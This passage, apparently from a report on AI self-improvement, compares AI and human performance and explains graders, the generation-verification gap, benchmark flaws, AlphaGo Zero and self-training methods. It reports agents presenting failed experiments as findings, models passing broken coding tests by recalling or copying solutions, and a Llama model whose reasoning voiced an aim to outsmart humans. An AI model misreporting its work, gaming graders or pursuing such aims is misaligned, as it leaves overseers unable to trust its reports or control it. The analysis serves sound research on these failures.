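Most of these effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The set-up may have favoured the AI somewhat, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner replied. These restrictions kept out AI-written messages, but a real campaign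 would not impose them. AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in text conversations between strangers, but this result does not cover speech, face-to-face meetings, or persuasion by someone the listener already trusts.

### Forecasting

Forecasting has an objective grader, since the event either happens or it doesn't. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

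Several research teams have tested AI systems on questions whose answers were already known and claimed that the systems match expert forecasters. The training data or search results in such tests may contain the answers. The claimed advantage can also be small. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives an example in which a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. But the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the model's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

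Live tournaments avoid the leak, and they show AI systems quickly closing the gap with the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, titled its report on the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". In an early 2026 tournament with 173 bots and 297 questions, Metaculus found the professionals still ahead, but only just. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the very best people slightly ahead in July 2026 and expected parity in about six months. On the ForecastBench leaderboard, the median of the superforecasters, people with exceptional records in such tournaments, remains first. Several AI systems are within the superforecasters' margin of error, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. That comparison is suggestive at best, because Lightning Rod sells forecasting models and the human panel last took part in 2024,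 on different questions.

The Metaculus Cup compares top humans and AI systems more fairly, by giving them the same questions, but each season has only about fifty. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, its average over fifty questions has a standard error of 0.014, about eight times the 0.0018 gap in the example above. Separating two forecasters that close would take roughly 12,000 questions. Winning one Cup would therefore be weak evidence that either side is better.

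### Complete jobs on a computer

AI systems do far worse when a task spreads over several programs and changes along the way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, check the order against email and bank records, respond to a new message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

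Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the test, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark, whose tasks took people about two minutes. The new version also gives partial credit, based on an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit. If each completed task earned full credit, the unfinished ones earned about 43% on average, so most failures involved more than one missed step at the end. The agents could operate the software well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

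The scores make the human baseline look more exact than it is. Two people completed each task during quality control, and the developers removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous, so people could do all of the remaining tasks by design. The baseline doesn't measure how often a typical office worker would succeed on a first attempt. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra. Still, a system that leaves four in five tasks unfinished is far from able to replace a competent person.

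### Open-ended research

The agents that recovered 97% of the gap in Anthropic's experiment had a numerical score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without such a score. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and was given the central question from one of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as if they were conference submissions.

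The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak negative results, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

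The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The study needed to be redesigned, but the agents only added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models may be better at judging research than at producing it, but acknowledge that two bad papers cannot establish this, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

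Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, compared with the agents' six days. But the reviewers' objections were specific, the scores were not close, and a repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced similar failures. This is decent evidence that mid-2026 agents could not carry out such a project alone, though not that they would fail at every kind of research.

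Evidence about smaller research decisions is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to propose a next step from the same point. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can often improve on a researcher's mistake, but these results don't show that they have better judgment overall.

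The same divide exists within the single task of writing code. Tests can show whether a program works, but whether another engineer can understand it and build on it is a matter of opinion. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as human code in this respect, though not all agree. These opinions do not establish that either Claude or human engineers are better at it, let alone that Claude is superhuman.

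### Do the clear wins depend on cheap checking?

| Task | Human comparison | Result | What it takes to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | World-class players | Clear AI win on average, with exploitable holes in Go | Apply the rules |
| Programming contests | Top finalists | Clear AI win | Run hidden tests |
| Mathematics contests | Best contestants under 20 | Tie at the maximum score | Expert graders mark six proofs |
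| Research mathematics | Everyone who had tried the problem | Some open problems solved, success rate unknown | Expert review, or a proof checker and a careful reader |
| Speeding up training code | A skilled researcher with 4–8 hours | Clear AI win | Run correctness checks and a timer |
| Persuasion by text | Elite debaters and canvassers | Clear AI win, most of which fades | Survey hundreds of people |
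| Forecasting | Professional forecasters | Near parity | Wait for the event |
| Complete computer tasks | Skilled users | AI completes about a fifth | Run a purpose-built script |
| Open-ended AI research | Authors of two papers | AI work rejected | Days of expert review |

Most of the clear wins are on tasks where a computer can check an answer in seconds or minutes. This is to be expected, because fast checks let a system practise on far more graded attempts than people could mark, and sometimes let it discard wrong answers during the task. OpenAI's system could keep trying after eight wrong submissions on the hardest ICPC problem because the judge marked each one wrong.

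Persuasion does not fit this explanation. One conversation reveals very little about who is more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues needed about a thousand for each human group. The AI was still more persuasive, apparently because it could write much more in the same time. Speed can therefore produce superhuman results even when performance is hard to grade. What the grader measures also matters. A loop that trained on changes in attitude could learn to make more claims whether or not they were true, since listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

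Forecasting fits better when the difficulty of checking answers includes the wait for them. Comparing a forecast with the outcome takes little effort, but a loop that predicts events six months ahead can complete only two rounds a year. Using questions whose outcomes are already known is faster, but the system may learn from leaked answers.

OSWorld 2.0 shows that an automatic grader is not enough for agents to succeed. A script scores most of each task, yet agents still fail most of the tasks. The scripts also took a lot of work to build. People had to write the tasks, recreate 31 websites, and solve every task themselves to make sure the scoring was fair. A grader for 108 tasks can measure a system, but it provides far less practice than a game that a program can play millions of times. This may be why progress has been slower on these tasks, although the benchmark itself cannot test that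 explanation.

AI systems' advantages over people are also easier to prove on tasks whose results are easy to check, so part of the pattern could come from measurement. If a system were already better than people at choosing research questions, that would be hard to demonstrate. But measurement cannot explain the two rejected papers, because the experts gave concrete reasons for their verdicts, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow from the experiments. The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems.

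## Choosing what grades each improvement

Automated checks that take little compute are often unreliable. A self-improvement loop can usually use any of several graders, and the choice determines which changes are kept. The table ranks six kinds of grader from most to least reliable.

| Grader | What it costs | What it misses | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Little to run, but someone has to state the task in a formal language | A formal statement that does not mean what people intended | Theorem proving, small pieces of critical software |
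| Game rules or exact simulator | Almost nothing per game, more for a detailed simulation | Situations that never came up, and differences between the simulation and the world | Games, scheduling, circuit design |
| Test suite | Little to run, a lot to write well | Bugs that no test covers | Programming |
| Learned reward model | Many human ratings at the start, then little per answer | Quality in answers unlike the rated ones | Helpfulness, style, single steps of reasoning |
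| AI judge with written criteria | At least one model call per answer, plus the work of writing the criteria | Mistakes the judge would make itself | Summaries, reports, first screening of proposals |
| The model's own opinion | Almost nothing | Its confident mistakes | Tasks where someone has shown that it can spot its own errors |

A proof checker without bugs never accepts an invalid proof. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues note that a theorem-proving loop can therefore run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. Game rules determine the winner just as exactly, but a program's record of wins covers only the opponents it has played, which is how KataGo's weakness went unnoticed.

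Reward models and AI judges both imitate human judgment. A reward model learns from answers that people have scored, while a judge is a general language model instructed to grade answers. The survey cites research in which judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own answers. As a system optimises harder against a reward model, the true quality of its answers rises and then falls, because more of the high scores come from the reward model's errors.

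Written criteria help an auditor most when they split a verdict into yes-or-no questions to check one at a time, but they don't guarantee good judgment. In SoundnessBench, one of the tests in the survey, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for soundness, and the models tended to be too optimistic.

A model is the least reliable grader of its own work, because it may well rate its own mistakes highly. The survey describes an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds. A single outside check in round three restored progress.

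Most graders in the table can check only the result. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines what happens to a model's written reasoning when training rewards only the final answer. In one test, a second model predicts the answer from the reasoning, with and without the original question. If the prediction changes, the reasoning was incomplete without the question. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that the answer depends on it. A self-improvement loop can therefore improve the answers without making the reasoning more useful to an auditor who relies on it.

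### The generation-verification gap

Even an unreliable grader can improve a model, as long as it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain this way. Their generation-verification gap is the gain in quality from keeping only the answers that the model itself rates highly. For a generator *f* and a verifier *g*, they define it as

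gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here J is average quality, û_g is the verifier's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. With simple filtering, w is 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. So 36 of the 54 it keeps are right, or about 67%, and the gap is about 27 points. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, and the check passes a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, the accuracy of the kept answers is

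pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If *a* and *b* are equal, this is just *p*, so filtering gains nothing. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by *a*/*b*. A check that passes 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones therefore produces the same 67%, but keeps only about 5 answers in 100 instead of 54.

The example assumes that the model gives a mixture of right and wrong answers to each question. If it always got the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong, filtering could leave a cleaner set of answers, but training on them would only teach the model to give the answers it already gives. Song and colleagues also require the training step to work. If training loses ε, the next model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

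They measured the gap on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers to each question and one check per answer. The smallest models gained nothing on mathematics with nearly every method of checking, although they got some of the answers right. Two other tasks show how much the gap depends on the task:

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | 4×4 Sudoku: accuracy | 4×4 Sudoku: gap |
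|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The task has to be easy to check for the particular model doing the checking. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either, so checking trivia answers adds almost nothing. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, and the largest model could almost triple its accuracy by filtering answers, but the smaller models failed at the check too.

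If the check in the example worked equally well in every round, the accuracy of the kept answers would climb from 67% to 86% and then 95%. But Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. This is probably because a model makes the same errors of judgment each time. If the check always passes the same wrong answers, a model trained perfectly on the first round's kept answers produces only answers that pass, so the second round has nothing to filter out.

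A separate grader can delay this, but it has to improve as the generator does. When the researchers paired different models, a more capable verifier widened the gap and a more capable generator narrowed it, because better generators make subtler mistakes. Combining checks also widened the gap. For the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model, the gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points when each of three checking methods was used alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The model did all three checks itself, so the same model can catch somewhat different errors when given different instructions.

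An operator should also subtract gains that don't come from better answers. In their first round, two of the models improved by more than the gap because training taught them to put answers in the format the scoring program needed to read them.

### Does self-training add anything new?

A model that trains on its own answers without outside feedback gains no new information, but it can still improve. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this as sharpening, in which self-training shifts probability towards the answers the model already rates best. Models often contain knowledge that they rarely use when they answer, and sharpening makes that knowledge easier to reach.

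Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and 40 different wrong answers 2% of the time each. The right answer is still the most likely one, so training the model to give its most likely answer would make it right every time. But if one wrong answer came up 30% of the time, the same training would make the model wrong every time.

In the simplest version that Huang and colleagues study, the model's score for an answer *y* to a question *x* is

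r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x),

the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. Computing this for one answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest score can be extremely hard, because there are so many possible answers. Self-training does some of this search in advance. Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each step. Their theory also requires coverage, meaning that the original model must already give good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can, in theory, do without it.

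This account covers only loops in which the model grades itself. An answer key or a proof checker supplies outside information, so training against one could teach a model something new. Researchers disagree about whether it does in practice.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It used pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries on every mathematics benchmark in the study. With 128 tries on one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

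A model can become more accurate while solving fewer kinds of problem. For example, the original model might solve problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 1%, while the trained model solves A on 90% and B never. With one try at each problem, the original averages 5.5% and the trained model 45%. With 256 tries at each, the average chance of at least one success is about 96% for the original and only 50% for the trained model.

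Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, because lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly. This is good evidence that the original models could already reason their way to these answers, but weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, because the mathematics models had at most 32 billion weights and trained mostly on small, fixed problem sets.

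The training method may explain much of the result. A loop that learns only from its own correct answers gets no reward from a problem it never solves. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the loop samples 16 answers, the loop has about a 0.16% chance of seeing a correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training stalls for this reason, and that using a curriculum to control which problems a model trains on can move the model past its original limit.

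*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training can create new abilities by making small steps reliable enough to combine into long solutions. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 tries. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries already has the ability. Either way, the trained model is more useful to someone running the loop.

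*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed and most recent test of the dispute. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the researchers tried to reproduce that gain without retraining the original model.

Sharpening the original model's probabilities did not work on these problems, though it added 2 to 4 points on an easier set. The researchers then used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, and let the original model write the rest. The trained model's tokens made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Making the original model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

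These results support much of the sharpening account, since the original model could write 96% of a good solution. But its probabilities were a poor guide to the few choices that needed to change, and training against correct answers supplied that information. The 4% borrowed from the trained model also understates that model's influence, because each borrowed token affected everything after it and the answers became almost twice as long. The sharpening method may have failed partly for technical reasons, because it left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

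The loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found may also be avoidable. With 256 tries, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Zhang and colleagues had to run both models at every step, so their method is a diagnosis, not a low-compute replacement for training. Their result still gives an operator good reason to measure pass@*k* at large *k* as well as ordinary accuracy, both before the loop starts and as it runs.

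### Errors in trusted graders

A self-improvement loop can go wrong if the outside information it relies on is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the most widely used tests of programming agents, gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and uses hidden tests to check whether its fix works. The selection process was seemingly careful, with three experts independently reviewing every candidate task before OpenAI chose the final 500.

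*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task required a function named get_annotation, although the bug report did not mention that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for, such as fixes to two other bugs. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

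The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a good model found difficult. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many AI benchmarks, had estimated.

Overly strict tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A loop that trained a model on such tasks could reward it as much for recalling public code as for fixing bugs.

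OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a human researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate team of engineers found 249. Some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

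Before the audit, the best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. It could have done so by guessing what the tests required, remembering the original fix or submitting an incomplete one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

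Mathematics benchmarks can have the same problem even when the comparison with the answer key is exact. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems written by mathematicians, and a program checks the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Expert mathematicians had reviewed the original problems, and a second review of a random sample found errors in only about 1 in 20. A later analysis by Epoch AI put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate. The 42% figure emerged after an AI-assisted review, which Epoch AI said in May had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

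A grader that accepts wrong answers teaches the model mistakes, whereas one that rejects right answers mostly just wastes good attempts. The model in the earlier example is right 40% of the time. If a strict test suite passes 60% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones, about 95% of the accepted answers are right. If a lenient suite passes 98% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, only 69% are. This comparison no longer holds if a strict test rejects every normal solution to a task, because then only memorised or oddly specific answers earn a reward.

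An audit for training should therefore look closely at answers that passed. OpenAI's first audit chose tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient.

### Does improvement follow the grader?

Chen and colleagues suggest that self-improvement is stronger when the grader is stronger, but call this a pattern they observed in the literature, "not a measured law". Their best examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve improved parts of Google's computing infrastructure. Language models that criticise their own reasoning without outside feedback have a much weaker record, and most newer systems in the survey add a test, a search or a solver.

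Strong graders are most common on tasks where a system can also make many attempts using few resources, so either advantage could explain the results in these examples. Researchers may also be less likely to report a loop that failed, so the survey may miss cases where a strong grader did not help.

The experiments by Song and colleagues are better evidence because they held the generator fixed and changed only the verifier. More capable verifiers produced larger gaps, which is consistent with the survey's claim. However, the experiments measured only the gain available from one round of filtering with older models, so they don't show how far a complete loop would go.

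Several results do not fit a simple ranking of graders by type. Using a model's own judgment as the grader added 17 points on Sudoku but almost nothing on trivia. The survey cites a method that improved code generation without any grader, by training the model on its own samples, generated with the least likely tokens excluded. Sharpening could explain that gain, but a ranking of graders would not have predicted it. OSWorld 2.0, which is graded mostly automatically, is another exception.

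The ranking is a sensible guide to which grader to try first, but a grader's error rates on the current model's answers are a better indication of its quality than its type. An operator can estimate these rates by taking 200 ungraded answers, having experts or a more reliable grader label them, and counting how many right and wrong ones the loop's grader passes. If 120 of the 200 are wrong and the grader passes 30% of those, the standard error of that 30% is about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a useful filter from a nearly useless one. The operator needs to repeat this every few rounds with fresh answers, because a growing share of the model's remaining mistakes are ones the grader passes.

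## Loops that retrain the model on its own attempts

If a grader makes no mistakes, a model can learn from millions of its own attempts without anyone labeling them. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. It learned only from games against itself, with the rules of Go as its grader. Language models can learn from their own attempts in a similar way, but they seldom have such a reliable grader, and so far they have gained much less.

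### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search that used the network to look ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a value, *v*, that predicts who will win. Training started from random weights, so both outputs were useless at first. The program then repeated three steps.

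1. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations. Each followed a line of play to a position that the search had not yet examined, and the network evaluated that position. At every step of a simulation, the program took the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions already found beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits, so it favours promising moves that the search has hardly tried. The final visit counts gave a new set of move probabilities, π.
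2. It played a whole game against itself, choosing the moves from π. The rules then gave the result, *z*, which was +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others.
3. It adjusted the network's weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. The improved network then guided the search in later games.

Training reduced the following loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

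The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If *v* was 0.6, this term is 0.16 if the player won and 2.56 if the player lost. The second term is small when the network gives high probability to the same moves as the search. If the search put all its probability on one move, this term is 2.3 when the network gave that move 10% and 0.1 when it gave 90%. The last term penalizes large weights θ, with *c* set to 0.0001.

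The loop works because the search plays far better than the network alone. The final version had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Training teaches the network to produce in one step roughly what took 1,600 simulations to find. Game results also correct the search, because a move that looks good but loses games gets a lower value. The next search starts from this better network, so it finds better moves again. When language models filter their own answers, by contrast, the generation-verification gap closes within a few rounds.

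AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the method's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. A direct comparison supports this. A network of the same design that learned from human games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

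### The 55% gate

Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Only the best network generated new training games, so a bad update could not spoil the data.

If the games are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing this gate.

| True chance of winning each game | Chance of passing |
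|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

A candidate equal to the network it challenged would win 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it would pass about 2% of the time, or 2.6% if exactly 220 wins were enough. The three-day run produced about 700 candidates. If all of them had been equal to the networks they challenged, about 14 would have passed by luck, though replacing a network with an equal one does little harm.

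The gate was strict enough to reject about nine in ten networks with a true win rate of 52%. Training continued from the latest weights whether or not they passed, so small gains could accumulate until a later network cleared the gate. A loop that discards every rejected change would lose most small improvements at the same threshold.

The calculation may also overstate the gate's reliability. Both players always chose their most-visited move in these games, so some games may have been very similar. If the 400 games carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, a network of equal strength would pass roughly 15% of the time.

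AlphaZero, the successor that DeepMind applied to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that DeepMind updated continually, always using the latest weights to generate games. AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. It also dropped the use of rotated and reflected boards as extra training data and used nearly the same settings for all three games.

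AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under two, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. These times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating games. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. The win over AlphaGo Zero suggests that a self-play loop can work without a gate when the rules score every game. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing the gate, because much else had changed between the two systems.

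### Training on correct solutions

A language model usually has no search that finds better answers as reliably as AlphaGo Zero's found better moves. It can still be trained on those of its own attempts that reach the right answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using thousands of questions with known answers but only a handful of examples with the reasoning written out.

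In each round, the model wrote its reasoning and an answer to every question, and the loop kept the attempts with correct answers. For the questions it got wrong, the model tried again with the correct answer as a hint. If it then reached that answer, the loop stored the reasoning without the hint. Zelikman and colleagues then trained the original GPT-J on everything the loop had kept and used the resulting model for the next round. They restarted from the original each time to avoid overfitting.

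On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the loop raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning reached only 60.0%, while GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% when trained the same way. The loop ran until the score stopped rising, and the published figure is from the best round. Picking the best round can inflate a score, but with 1,221 test questions it could not account for a gain of 36 points.

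The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7% after 36 rounds without hints and another 10 with them. The main obstacle was that the model learned nothing from problems it could not solve. Its final training set covered only 28.7% of the available problems, and hints accounted for 0.5 percentage points of that. The starting model also has to be capable enough. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin the process even on simple addition.

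The loop also keeps bad reasoning when the model reaches the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer on 20% of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It guesses correctly on 16% of all questions, so 36% of its answers are correct, but 44% of the reasoning the loop keeps comes from guesses. In the experiments, taking more varied samples increased the share of correct answers that came with bad reasoning. On addition problems, the written working eventually became meaningless.

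### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

STaR discards wrong attempts, but reinforcement learning can use them too. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward *r*, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then weights each attempt by

(r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

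Open-Reasoner-Zero is a typical result. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using 57,000 mathematics problems. The model's average score on a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.8 to 48.6. The weights change after every batch of attempts, so this method has no separate rounds like STaR's.

To keep improving, the model needs problems that it solves some of the time. As it improves, more of a fixed set becomes too easy to teach it anything, while the hardest problems may stay out of reach. Someone then has to write new problems and work out the answers, which is the main reason researchers have tried to make models invent their own problems.

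### Models that invent their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input. A computer runs the program twice to get the correct output and check that the problem is usable. It rejects programs whose two outputs differ or that use certain risky packages. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

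The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts on which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The reward for a problem is 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight tries, 0.125 if it gets it right seven times in eight, and zero if the problem is impossible. The loop started with a single example, a program that returns its input.

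Retraining raised the average benchmark score of a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2 to 50.4. Zhao and colleagues point out that this beat every comparable model that had learned from human-written problems, including Open-Reasoner-Zero. But many of those models started from different versions of Qwen, and the results are more mixed when the starting model is the same.

| Starting model | Before training | Best result with human-written problems | With self-invented problems |
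|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Training on self-invented problems gave the best result for one of the three models and came close for the other two. This is impressive for a method that needs no collection of problems, but it is not good evidence that self-invented problems are generally better, because the training methods also differed.

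Training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and used prompting alone to get the model to propose problems, the score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Showing the proposer some of its earlier problems and asking for something different had a larger effect. Without this step, the score fell to 43.8.

The loop ran continuously, and larger models kept improving for longer. A model with 3 billion weights levelled off at about 200 training steps on tasks like those it had trained on, while models with 7 and 14 billion continued to improve. The Llama model also produced some strange reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This passage does not establish that the model had such a goal, but the loop graded only the answers to coding problems,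 so it would not have penalised the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such loops still need oversight.

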